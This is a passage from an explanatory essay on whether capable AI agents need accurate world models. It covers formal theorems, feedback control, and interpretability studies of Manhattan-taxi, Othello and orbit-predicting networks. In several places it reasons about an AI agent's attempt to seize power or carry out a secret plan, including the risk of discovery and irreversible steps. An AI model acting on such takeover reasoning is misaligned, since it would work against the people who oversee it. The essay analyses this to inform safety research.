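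1/(2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

The first term shrinks quickly as the number of attempts grows, but the second doesn't shrink. The two bounds compare as follows when δ = 0.1.

| P | Depth of goals | 2025 bound | 2026 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99 | 0.075 | 0.044 |
| 0.5 | 999 | 0.024 | 0.033 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.0150 | 0.0137 |
| 0.01 | 999 | 0.0047 | 0.0025 |

The newer bound is tighter at moderate depths, but the older one eventually becomes tighter as depth increases if the failure rate stays the same. Lu and colleagues report a larger advantage for their newer bound, partly because they use the same value of n in both formulas, even though n is the number of attempts in one and the number of sub-goals in the other.

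More importantly, under the newer theorem, an agent that is competent at goals involving one transition must have an accurate estimate of that transition, but it can be wrong about everything else. To decide whether to certify a transition, auditors need its true probability or a good estimate of it. The test is therefore a way to audit an agent in an environment they already understand.

In a test environment with 20 states, fewer than half of the transitions passed. With a permitted failure rate of 1%, 26% passed when the questions involved 25 attempts and 3.2% when they involved 400. With a permitted failure rate of 10%, 46% passed at 25 attempts and about 25% at 400.

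Lu and colleagues then put an agent in a maze with 625 cells. The agent had learned from 30,000 random moves. They placed a key and a door where the relevant transitions had passed the test, and a pen and paper where they had not. The agent found the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but when its task was to reach the pen and paper, it repeatedly walked into walls and got stuck in loops. It completed the long key-and-door task with a model that was wrong about much of the maze, because the model was accurate along the route it needed. Two tasks in one maze can only illustrate the idea, however, and errors in the model were bound to affect this agent because it planned with an explicit model.

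The same paper also proves that an agent's failures reveal little about its world model. For any set of goals at which an agent fails, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behavior would be competent. An observer who sees only the failures therefore can't tell whether the agent has wrong beliefs or plans badly with correct ones.

### New circumstances and causal models

In 2024, Richens and Everitt proved a related theorem about agents that cope with changes in the world. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* explains the intuition behind it. The world can be represented as a network of causes and effects that includes the agent's decision and its payoff. If the agent can keep its payoff high while other parts of the network change, it must know how the factors that directly affect the payoff work. It must also know what affects those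 factors, and so on back through the network.

An agent needs more knowledge to cope with new circumstances than to pursue new goals in familiar ones. Suppose a warning light at a junction comes on whenever the road floods, in the same time step. A driver can plan well by knowing how often the two occur together, without knowing which causes the other. But if someone unplugs the light, a driver who thinks the light causes the flood will expect a dry road. Richens and colleagues show that an agent generally cannot infer the direction of causation from transition probabilities alone, so it can meet the conditions of the 2025 theorem without knowing that direction.

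An agent trying to seize power would probably need some causal knowledge, because its attempt would change how people and institutions behaved. But the 2024 theorem concerns agents that can adapt to a large set of changes. An agent whose plan had to work under only two or three particular changes would need to understand only the causes relevant to those.

### The good regulator theorem

People sometimes support the same conclusion with a much older theorem, from Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator here is anything that responds to a system to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does. Conant and Ashby said their theorem showed that building a model was necessary, whereas engineers had thought it optional.

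Conant and Ashby's theorem shows only that, among the regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible, the simplest always responds to the same state of the system with the same action. They call this pattern of responses a model, but the pattern could be the same action in every state. For example, if a locked gate keeps out every kind of animal, the best and simplest gatekeeper locks it every night. By Conant and Ashby's definition, this gatekeeper is a model of the animals even without knowing which ones are outside.

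In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) wrote that the theorem's original paper had what "may be the most misleading title and summary" ever to appear on a math paper, and offered a repaired version in which the regulator can store only limited information about what it has observed. Wentworth argues that, under fairly general conditions, the best regulator that keeps no unnecessary information must then build a real internal model of the system.

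Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, makes a similar criticism of the good regulator theorem and a related principle in control theory. Both define "model" so loosely that the term covers systems that don't use one. Thobani thinks a real model has to make predictions that represent features of the system, in a form the agent can use.

The 2025 theorem meets the first requirement because it recovers predictions about the environment from the agent's choices, with a limit on their error. The gatekeeper would fail the theorem's test, since nobody could learn the animals' habits from someone who always does the same thing. The theorem does not meet the second requirement, because it does not show whether the agent can use the recovered predictions.

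### What success does not prove

Richens and colleagues' theorem shows that an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the transition probabilities. They say explicitly that it doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan. An enormous table listing the best action for every goal and history would contain the same information without predicting anything. Whether an agent plans with its model matters a great deal to someone who wants to find the model inside a network and read the agent's plans from it, though it may not matter to someone who wants to know what the agent can do.

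The recovered model can also differ from what the agent believes. An agent might understand its environment well but plan badly, so a model recovered from its choices would reflect less than it knows. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that avoids this problem by assuming that the agent chooses competently given its own beliefs. The same questions then recover those beliefs, whether or not they are true. For instance, the visitor with the old map of the example town would reveal a belief that the lane from C to E exists.

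Nobody has shown that any real agent meets the theorem's assumptions. The world outside a simulation doesn't meet them, because it changes and no agent sees all of it. For dangerous plans, the most important assumption is that the agent can always return to an earlier state, since the proof depends on trying the same action from the same state repeatedly. An attempt to seize power is likely to include steps that nobody can repeat or undo, and the theorem doesn't show how well an agent must understand those steps.

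Richens and colleagues infer from this that training an agent to succeed at a wide range of long tasks must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the environment, which may not be feasible in many real environments. They conclude that agents in those environments will have to keep learning as they act, at a pace limited by how quickly they can interact with the world.

The theorem's conclusion also depends on the agent having a wide range of goals, and a dangerous agent might have only one. An explainer on the forum LessWrong, *How much information does an optimal policy contain about …*, considers an agent that perfectly maximizes one fixed reward based on the state of the world. It assumes that the agent chooses each action based on the current state and that an observer initially considers all possible environments equally likely. For nearly any reward, learning the agent's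 whole policy then gives the observer log₂ A bits of information about the environment for each state, where A is the number of actions.

For the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits. A full model of that environment consists of 1,900 independent probabilities, so perfect performance at that one goal would prove only that the agent contained a tiny part of the information in the model. The agent might contain far more, but its success would not be evidence of it.

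## The case that local competence and feedback are enough

An agent that needs so little information to pursue one goal may be able to get the rest by looking. Rodney Brooks's 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation" is the best-known defense of this idea. Richens and colleagues summarize it as the claim that all intelligent behavior can emerge from agents that sense and act in a loop, without an explicit representation of the world. They think the success of agents trained without an explicit model has largely borne out Brooks's claim, though such agents may have learned implicit models.

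Brooks (1990) wrote in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that "the world is its own best model". It is always up to date and contains every detail, so the agent only has to sense it "appropriately and often enough". Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, wandered around offices collecting empty soda cans. Its parts did not send each other messages. The can finder steered the robot until its arm was in front of a can, and the arm began to move when sensors showed that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. If a person put a can in the hand, the arm carried it off too, although no plan had allowed for this. LeCun's complaint that language agents go straight from the present state to an action also applies to Herbert.

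Builders of self-driving vehicles for the US Defense Department turned to a similar approach in the 1980s. Early programs tried to build a three-dimensional model of the road ahead and plan a path along it, but they could not recover the road's shape accurately from camera images. Two teams then succeeded with programs that found the road in each image and steered to stay on it.

In *The Psychology of Thinking*, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon describes the path of an ant walking home across a beach. The path has so many turns that it could be mistaken for an expert skier's track. But the ant knows only roughly where home is, and it deals with each obstacle when it gets there. Simon concludes that the path is complex because the surface of the beach is complex, not because the ant is. An intricate course of action is therefore poor evidence of a detailed plan.

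Simon extended the hypothesis to people, but treated a person's memory as part of the environment that the person adapts to. A "simple" agent in this sense may still need a lot of stored knowledge. Simon also noted that the ant is easy to trap in long detours.

### How feedback replaces knowledge

Suppose someone wants to keep a house at 20°C when it is 0°C outside. If the house loses 100 watts of heat for each degree of difference, a heater running constantly at 2,000 watts keeps it there. But if the true loss is 125 watts per degree, the house settles at 16°C, and if an open window raises the loss to 200 watts, it settles at 10°C. A thermostat that switches a 5,000-watt heater on below 20°C and off above it works in all three cases, by running the heater 40%, 50% or 80% of the time. It doesn't require an estimate of the heat loss, only that switching the heater on warms the house. If an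 electrician connected the thermostat to an air conditioner by mistake, the house would keep getting colder.

An agent that chooses the size of its corrections needs to know slightly more. Let g be the true effect of one unit of action and ĝ the effect the agent expects. When the agent observes an error e, it tries to remove all of it by taking e/ĝ units of action, which leaves an error of

e(1 − g/ĝ).

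Repeated corrections shrink the error as long as g/ĝ, the ratio of an action's true effect to the effect the agent expects, is between 0 and 2. An agent that expects twice the true effect halves its error each time, so ten corrections reduce it about a thousandfold. If the agent is wrong about the direction of the effect, or expects less than half its true size, its corrections make the error grow. An agent that is unsure of the size of the effect can therefore make small corrections, which only require it to know the direction.

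To reach a distant goal, engineers often use receding-horizon control, in which a controller plans many steps ahead, carries out only the first few, observes the result and plans again. For example, if a ship's navigator misjudges the current and the ship drifts off course by one mile in every hundred, it will be 30 miles off after 3,000 miles without a check. If the navigator instead finds the ship's position and sets a new course every 50 miles, the ship is never more than half a mile from where the navigator thinks it is, however long the voyage.

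The same reasoning improves the earlier bound on prediction errors. With ε = 0.001, the error in predicted reward over 1,000 steps could be as large as about 500. If the agent observes the state every m steps and predicts afresh, the bound for each stretch is εm(m + 1)/2. A horizon of H steps contains H/m stretches, so the errors add up to at most

εH(m + 1)/2.

With an observation every ten steps, this comes to 5.5. The bound also grows linearly with the horizon instead of quadratically.

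These frequent checks limit the agent's errors about its current state, but they don't ensure that it heads in the right direction. A navigator who always knows the ship's position will still sail to the wrong place if the chart shows the port on the wrong coast. The agent still needs a model accurate enough to choose a useful direction for its next few steps.

### Errors that make no difference

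Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* that a globally accurate model is sufficient for planning but not necessary, and that an agent with limited capacity could not learn one anyway. In an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a model used to decide whether a drawer will open can leave out the drawer's texture but must include the possibility that the drawer is latched.

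Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this idea an exact form. Let v(s) be an estimate of the total reward an agent can expect from state s onward. A planner can improve the estimate by looking one step ahead and calculating the average of

r + γv(s′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The average depends on the agent's rule for choosing actions and on the model's transition probabilities. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of rules and value functions, if they give the same average for every rule, function and state in question. A planner that uses only those rules and functions will reach the same conclusions with either model.

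In the five-junction town, B and C are both two moves from E. Suppose a driver's model swaps them, so that north from A leads to C and east leads to B. If the driver wants only to reach E, B and C have the same value, so the model's values are still correct. Using this model, the driver may plan to go north to C, north again to D and then east. The driver goes north, sees that this is B, turns east and still reaches E in three moves. A driver who followed the original plan without looking would get stuck at B, which has no street to the north. The error is harmless only because the driver can see the junctions, and it would matter if the driver also had a parcel for C.

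A model that has to be right for only one value function can be much smaller than a full model. The environment in Richens and colleagues' experiment has 20 states and 5 actions, so a full model of it contains 1,900 independent probabilities. If the rewards are known, a model for one value function needs only 100 averages, one for each pair of state and action. Each further function that adds new information fixes another 100 numbers, so 19 such functions in total fix the whole model. Planning usually involves several functions, so a real planner needs a model somewhere between these two extremes. Grimm and colleagues prove that as the set of value functions and rules for choosing actions grows, the range of adequate models shrinks until only the true one is left. This agrees with Richens and colleagues' theorem about agents with a wide range of goals.

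*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) points out that conventional methods of learning a model ignore how it will be used and may spend effort on irrelevant features. Grimm and colleagues compared models trained to predict the next state with models trained to give the right values, using data from random actions in small tasks such as moving through four connected rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. When they restricted the models' capacity, the models trained on values generally led to better behavior, especially under the tightest restrictions. They also see this principle in DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, whose model predicts what helps it choose a move rather than what the board will look like.

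It is hard to know in advance which errors in a world model won't matter, since planners tend to choose plans that rely on the model's mistakes. For example, a model that leaves out the latch on a drawer seems adequate until a plan depends on opening that drawer.

### What another try is worth

Someone who has forgotten the combination of a lock with four ten-digit dials may need 10,000 tries if the lock shows only whether the whole combination is right. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, the same person, knowing no more at the start, needs at most 40 tries because they can find one digit at a time.

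If a plan has 50 steps and an agent has a 90% chance of getting each one right, with a single try at each, it completes the plan only 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). If the agent instead notices every error and gets up to three independent tries at each step, it fails a given step only one time in a thousand and completes the plan 95% of the time (0.999⁵⁰). This improvement requires no new knowledge about the world, and on average the agent needs only about 56 tries instead of 50.

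If ten of the steps allow only one try, the chance of completing the plan falls to about 34% (0.9¹⁰ × 0.999⁴⁰). The table also covers cases where the agent misses some errors, each of which ruins the plan, and cases where some failures repeat.

| Tries at each of 50 steps | Chance of completing the plan |
|---|---|
| One try | 0.5% |
| Three tries, all errors noticed | 95% |
| Three tries, but only one at ten of the steps | 34% |
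| Three tries, 90% of errors noticed | 55% |
| Three tries, 50% of errors noticed | 7% |
| Three tries, but a 2% chance at each step that every try will fail | 35% |

In the last row, the agent has some false beliefs. It still gets 90% of its first tries right, but on average, at one step in 50, it misunderstands the problem and makes the same mistake three times.

On these figures, better knowledge would help most at the steps the agent can try only once. In the plan with ten such steps, making the agent perfect at the other 40 would raise its chance of success only to 35%, while making it 99% reliable at the ten would raise it to 87%.

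### Four conditions

Feedback can replace knowledge only if the agent notices its errors in time, can undo them, can make several attempts and faces nobody trying to mislead it. Kirsh (1991) gave an early account of such limits in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, a direct reply to Brooks. He argued that an agent can let the situation guide it only if enough cues are within view and following them has no irreversible bad effects later.

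A jigsaw puzzle is a nearly ideal case for relying on local competence and feedback. A correctly placed piece never interferes with a later one, and a player who can't decide between five pieces can try one and see whether it fits. Serving tea is harder, because the host has to work out how many cups to put on the tray before carrying it to the guests. Once everything is on the tray, the host can pour and stir by paying attention to little more than what is in front of them.

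An agent that relies on feedback must see its errors in time to correct them. A bather who keeps turning up the hot tap because the water is still cold may get scalded half a minute later. In the correction rule above, g/ĝ can be anything up to 2 if the agent sees the current error. The limit falls to 1 if its information is one step old, and to about 0.15 if it is ten steps old. An agent with slow feedback must therefore make small corrections and wait, or predict the delayed effect. Some effects appear too late for feedback to help at all. Kirsh's examples of tasks that need more than perception include taking precautions now against dangers the agent cannot sense.

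An agent can restore a damaged file from a backup, but it can't make people forget a secret it revealed, even if it notices the mistake immediately. Whether a mistake counts as reversible also depends on the time and effort needed to undo it. Simon's ant, for example, can walk back out of a long detour but may not get home before dark.

**Having tries to spare.** Each try takes time and money, and in a secret plan it also risks discovery. Suppose the agent in the 50-step plan notices all its errors, but one in ten failed tries alerts someone who stops the plan. The plan's chance of success falls from 95% to 55%, the same as if the agent had missed a tenth of its errors. Trying again also helps only if the new try changes what was wrong. For example, someone who enters a combination into the wrong lock because they misremember which one it opens won't succeed by entering it more carefully.

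Kirsh lists activities involving other agents among those that require prediction. An opponent can hide an agent's errors or fake signs of success, and an agent that trusts this feedback will grow more confident in its mistake.

A single plan can meet these conditions at some steps and not at others. Much software work meets the first three, because tests can reveal an error in seconds and the agent can return to an earlier version. An attempt to seize a government would probably meet none of the four at its decisive moment, even if it had met them all during months of preparation.

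### Whether knowing what to try is itself a model

Defenders of world models can reply that an agent already has one if it knows what to try next. A thermostat works because its designer knew that heaters warm houses. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time must have learned a good deal about those steps, and it can use feedback only if it can tell what a failure means.

Brooks's work supports this reply. His laboratory's robot Toto recorded landmarks such as walls and corridors, linked adjacent ones, and navigated with the resulting map. Müller (2007) argues in *Is there a future for AI without representation?* that Brooks's systems have as much or as little representation as traditional AI, and that his real objection is to central control. A historical review, also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes Brooks's remark that critics often took the 1991 paper to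 advocate no representation at all.

So the agent has a model in some sense, but the model may be neither accurate nor extensive. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) show how weak that sense can be in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They prove that, in a world without chance events, an observer can always interpret a successful regulator, such as a thermostat, as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently as it acts and senses. The model the observer attributes to it can even be identical to the true environment.

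But the theorem also applies to a doorstop. An observer can interpret it as believing that the door is in an acceptable position and will stay there. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial because the supposed belief never changes. They contrast the doorstop with a detective who questions witnesses, rules out suspects, and revises beliefs in light of the evidence. Since even a doorstop has a model of its environment in this sense, we can't judge how much an agent understands from the fact that it has one.

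The reply is stronger when a step is unfamiliar. If only one of a thousand possible actions will work and the agent can't tell which kind is promising, three tries give it a 0.3% chance of success. If it understands the problem well enough to narrow the choice to four, three tries give it a 75% chance. An agent attempting something new therefore needs to understand the obstacle in front of it, but it doesn't need that understanding when the plan begins. If there is time when it reaches the obstacle, it can read the instructions, ask someone or run a small test.

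## Whether the world models that AI systems learn are fragmented

An agent that looks up information as it works still starts with what it learned in training. The best-known evidence that training produces fragmented world models is the Manhattan experiment that Vafa and colleagues published in 2024. In September 2026, another team examined the internals of one of the same networks and found a largely accurate map, which changes what the experiment is evidence for.

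### Learning Manhattan from directions

Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. They used records of taxi rides to write routes as lists containing the start, the destination, the compass direction of each move and an end marker. They then trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, to predict the next item in these lists, without giving them a map.

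The researchers used three sets of training routes: 2.9 million shortest paths; 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, for which they randomly altered street lengths to imitate traffic; and 91 million random walks, which wander through the city before reaching the destination.

On trips that were not in their training data, all the networks produced valid routes between 96% and 99% of the time, and the network trained on shortest paths found the shortest route 97% of the time. Nearly 100% of the next turns they predicted were legal. A probe could read the taxi's current intersection from their internal activity more than 90% of the time.

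### Why legal moves are weak evidence

Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect Four to show that making legal moves is weak evidence that a system has learned a model of the board. Players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. With 1,000 rows, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

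The program does well because different boards can allow the same moves for a long time. In one pair of boards, some sequence of four moves is legal on only one board, but about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both. A model that is right 99% of the time may therefore have captured almost none of its world's structure.

Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations. Their compression test compares two routes to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. Suppose a program for the five-junction town correctly allows east, south and west when the car first reaches D, whether it came by "north, east" or "east, north". But if the car came by "east, north", drives to E and comes back, the program no longer allows the street west to B. The program fails the test because it accepts "east, west, west" after the first route and rejects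 it after the second, even though it predicted the next move correctly when the car first reached D by either route.

The distinction test takes routes to two different states and checks whether the model can tell the states apart. "North" leads to B, and "east, north" leads to D. Every move legal at B is also legal at D, but three pairs of moves are legal only from B: "east, east", "east, south" and "south, east". A model that identifies only one of these three differences has a recall of one third. If it also wrongly treats "south, north" as legal only from B, one of the two differences it identifies is real, so its precision is one half.

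| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A perfect model would score 1 on all three measures. The random-walk network distinguished different states almost perfectly, but half the time it treated two routes to the same state differently. The same network had a perfect compression score when the test covered only the next move.

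The compression test is strict because it samples 30 continuations for each pair of routes, and a single disagreement fails the pair. If each continuation independently had a 98% chance of passing, only about 55% of the pairs would pass (0.98³⁰). A score of 0.50 is therefore compatible with a fairly low error rate per continuation.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, adding false streets only when a route couldn't be drawn with real ones. The map still contained streets labeled with impossible directions and others that would have to pass over other streets. For comparison, they took correct routes and altered moves at random, about as often as the network made mistakes. The map drawn from these routes looked much more like Manhattan, so they concluded that the network did not simply have the right map and make occasional mistakes. This comparison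 assumes that a system with the right map would make mistakes at random moments, and the later study found that the network's mistakes were far from random.

### What a detour does

To find out whether incoherence matters in practice, Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the network's chosen move with another legal one, leaving enough moves to reach the destination. The table shows how many routes were still valid when they chose the replacement at random.

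| Chance of a detour at each move | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

When they instead chose the legal move that the network gave the lowest probability, the random-walk network's success rate fell to 51% at the highest frequency of detours.

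The shortest-path network's training routes average about 38 moves. If each move has a 1% chance of being a detour, about a third of routes that long will contain at least one. Roughly a third of the network's routes failed at that detour rate, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail.

These networks received some feedback, because the list they were continuing showed the move the taxi had actually made. The shortest-path network couldn't use this information because it had trained only on efficient routes, and a taxi that had strayed from one was unlike anything in its training data (out of distribution). The random-walk network had trained on routes that wandered all over the city, and it recovered from most detours.

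### Othello and seating puzzles

Researchers have studied the same question with Othello, a two-player game on an 8×8 board. A player must place a disk so that it traps a line of the opponent's disks, which then change color, so one move can alter many squares. In 2023, Kenneth Li and other researchers trained a network on lists of Othello moves without showing it a board or the rules. The network almost always predicted legal moves. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the question was whether the network relied on superficial statistics or kept track of the board.

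Probes could decode the board from the network's activity. When researchers edited that activity so that the probe decoded a different board, the network switched to moves that were legal on the edited board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven different language models on Othello and recovered the board layout from all of them, with up to 99% accuracy.

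The editing experiment is stronger evidence than the probes, because a network may represent a fact without using it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that even a single-layer network encodes the Othello board, but only deeper networks use that encoding to choose moves.

Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to two of the original Othello networks. The network trained on games of random legal moves had a compression score of 0.98, while the one trained on championship games scored zero. With a 10% chance of a detour at each move, the first still completed 97% of its games legally, and the second only 5%. Good players visit a small part of the positions that the rules allow, just as shortest paths cover few of the ways to cross Manhattan. The championship network therefore lacked soundness, the property of never producing an illegal move after any legal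 sequence of moves. An opponent could exploit this by deliberately playing unusual moves, as researchers have done in chess.

Vafa and colleagues also gave large language models puzzles about three people in three seats, with clues such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible, and its compression score was 0.21. Qwen 1.5 110B had the best score, 0.53, and solved 98% of the puzzles. These scores are probably too high, since the researchers tested only five continuations for each pair of clue sets. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are poor evidence about current models.

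### A bag of heuristics

In 2024, researchers examined the neurons of the Othello network that had learned from random games. They concluded that even this network probably works out the board with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of rules that each deal with a small part of the board, rather than with one general method. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just moved to square A4 and squares B4 and C4 are occupied. It shifts the network's record toward showing B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The neuron doesn't respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It sometimes responds when it shouldn't, but later layers usually correct the record.

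Other neurons activate when the disks are arranged in a way that makes a particular move legal. There are 1,036 such arrangements, and the researchers found neurons in three of the network's eight layers that matched about three-quarters of them almost perfectly. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contained a more general method.

A patchwork of this kind can still produce coherent behavior, since the network trained on random games came close to a perfect compression score. Enough overlapping local rules can model the board accurately. But they may not cover every position, so this explanation fits well with rare mistakes in unusual positions.

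Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the probability the network gives to illegal moves stays low but rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58 of a possible 60. They also looked for signs of rule violations in the network's internal activity. A simple detector, which measured how far the activity shifted from one move to the next, scored an illegal move higher than a legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A refined version reached about 75%. These detectors are too unreliable to use as an alarm, but they show that the activity carries some trace of a broken rule, which can be detected without training on examples of violations.

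### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

A coherent model should also help with new questions about the same world. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a network trained on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. The network's squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the squared error from assuming the planet hadn't moved.

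Newton's law says that the gravitational force between a planet and its sun is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers gave the network some examples of the true force and trained it further to predict the rest. They then used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. In five samples of solar systems they got five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance plays no part. A much simpler method, which had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so the examples contained enough information.

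They also tested three language models that were advanced at the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given a planet's path and the force at ten of 450 points, and most of its estimates for the other points were poor. The test was small, and the prompt did not label the numbers as forces.

In the same study, the researchers trained Othello networks further to draw the board. The boards they drew were often wrong but had exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The researchers concluded that the networks often recover "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves, and tend to treat different boards alike when they have the same legal moves.

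But the networks learned more from the game than which moves are legal. A transformer that had first learned to predict Othello moves then learned to judge with 96% accuracy which color had more disks on the board, while an identical network that started from scratch reached only 75%.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure with planets to how the original experiment represented positions. The experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the network started training with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. It learned the order of the bins only roughly, and without accurate distances it couldn't compute a force that depends on distance.

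Liu and colleagues trained new networks on ordinary numbers and added noise to the past positions so that the networks would learn to handle their own small errors. A network given 100 past positions then encoded the size and shape of each orbit's ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well. This resembles the method of Johannes Kepler, who described planetary orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. When the researchers limited the input to the last two positions, the network encoded the force almost perfectly instead.

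The Keplerian network predicted orbits more accurately, because using a long record makes it less sensitive to noise. Its model works well for an undisturbed planet, but if a rocket pushed the planet, the old ellipse would no longer apply. Someone who knew the force could predict the new path immediately. An agent that plans to change the world needs a model that still works after the agent has acted. Liu and colleagues checked only whether their networks represented the force, in a simplified version of the task, and did not test whether the networks could apply it to new problems.

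### The map inside the taxi network

Vafa and colleagues had inferred the Manhattan networks' maps from their routes. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked for the map inside the random-walk network. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activity whenever the taxi was there and subtracted the average over all intersections. The resulting direction in the space of possible activity serves as a signature of that intersection.

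For 99.6% of intersections, these signatures identified the taxi's location at least 90% of the time on new rides. The signature of an intersection also contained the exact set of legal moves there in 99.4% of cases. The evidence about where the streets lead is somewhat weaker. Given a state of the network and a possible move, probes predicted the correct next intersection 89.2% of the time at intersections held out of their training.

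To find out whether the network used the signatures, Beckmann and colleagues "teleported" the taxi. Suppose the taxi is one move west of its destination, so the right move is east. The researchers would remove the signature of the taxi's real intersection from the network's activity and add the signature of another, say the one a move south of the destination. If the network relies on the signatures, it should then choose north. In 200 such scenes, the network chose the move that suited the false location 93% of the time. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it only 8% of the time when the researchers used the signatures of random intersections.

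They also found a "goal compass", a pattern of activity that encodes the direction from the taxi to its destination. When they removed it, more than 99% of the network's moves remained legal, but its success at reaching the most distant destinations fell from 94% to 23%. The network therefore uses different information to keep the taxi on the streets and to guide it to its destination.

### How the network loses its place

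Beckmann and colleagues found that the network sometimes loses track of its position because the signatures of different intersections overlap. This could explain the illegal moves even if the map is good.

The network's activity at each layer is a list of 1,600 numbers, but the signatures of 4,516 intersections lie mostly within 244 dimensions. At most 244 directions in such a space can be at right angles to one another, so many of the signatures must point in similar directions. Researchers call this superposition. On average, the angle between a signature and the one closest to it in direction is about 48 degrees, so a signal for one intersection also registers at about two-thirds strength (cos 48° ≈ 0.67) as a signal for the other.

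Suppose the signal for the true intersection has a strength of 300. The neighbor's signature then registers at about 200, so random noise would have to close a gap of about 100 for the wrong intersection to register more strongly. If the true signal weakens to 150, the neighbor registers at about 100, and the gap shrinks to about 50. The network may then favor moves that are legal at the wrong intersection but illegal at the true one. To test this explanation, the researchers weakened the signal and added noise in cases where the network had its location right, and it began to make illegal moves.

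Most mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar signatures, so a move that is legal at the mistaken intersection is usually legal at the real one too. The network also computes its location partly from the positions it recorded over the last several moves, which helps it recover from errors. On difficult rides, it identified the wrong intersection at about 1.5% of steps and recovered within five steps about two-thirds of the time.

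The harmful mistakes cluster in situations that training almost never covered. The rides used to draw the strange map were typically 32 moves from start to destination, compared with 9 in training. The signal was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of those on ordinary rides and 5.4% of those on the difficult ones, but they accounted for 57% of the illegal moves. Randomly altering correct routes, as Vafa and colleagues did for comparison, would not reproduce this pattern.

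Beckmann and colleagues also traced the low compression score to errors the network made during long continuations, although the score seems to imply that the network had already misplaced the taxi before they began. They examined 146 pairs of routes that met at the same intersection. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the network had correctly located the taxi at the end of both routes. When the researchers kept the routes the same and changed only the destination, the score fell from 0.98 for destinations up to four moves away to 0.17 for those more than 60 moves away.

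A high compression score can also be misleading. Early in training, a smaller network scored 0.40, although fewer than 2% of its difficult rides stayed on real streets. Its predictions after the two routes often agreed but were wrong.

Finally, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the taxi's true location after every move and repeated the tests on the random-walk network.

| Test | Before | After |
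|---|---|---|
| Difficult rides with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Success with adversarial detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.52 | 0.69 |

These improvements are good evidence that losing track of the taxi's location was one of the network's main problems. But more than a quarter of the rides with detours still failed. Some of these failures may come from errors in the map, since the evidence that the network learned where every street leads is imperfect. The researchers also had to supply the taxi's true location themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that the network could fix the problem unaided.

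### Better and worse training

The same methods gave a very different result for the networks trained on shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues compared five networks, including two smaller ones from a separate project.

| Training | Intersections identified reliably | Next intersection correct | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
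| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, smaller network | 99.7% | 81.9% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, smaller network, extra objective | 99.9% | 94.8% | 78.5% |

The networks in the first two rows did have poor maps, so the original conclusion holds for them. They had also learned a goal compass, which helps explain how they could do well on ordinary trips. A sense of direction and a memory of common routes are enough until something forces the taxi off those routes.

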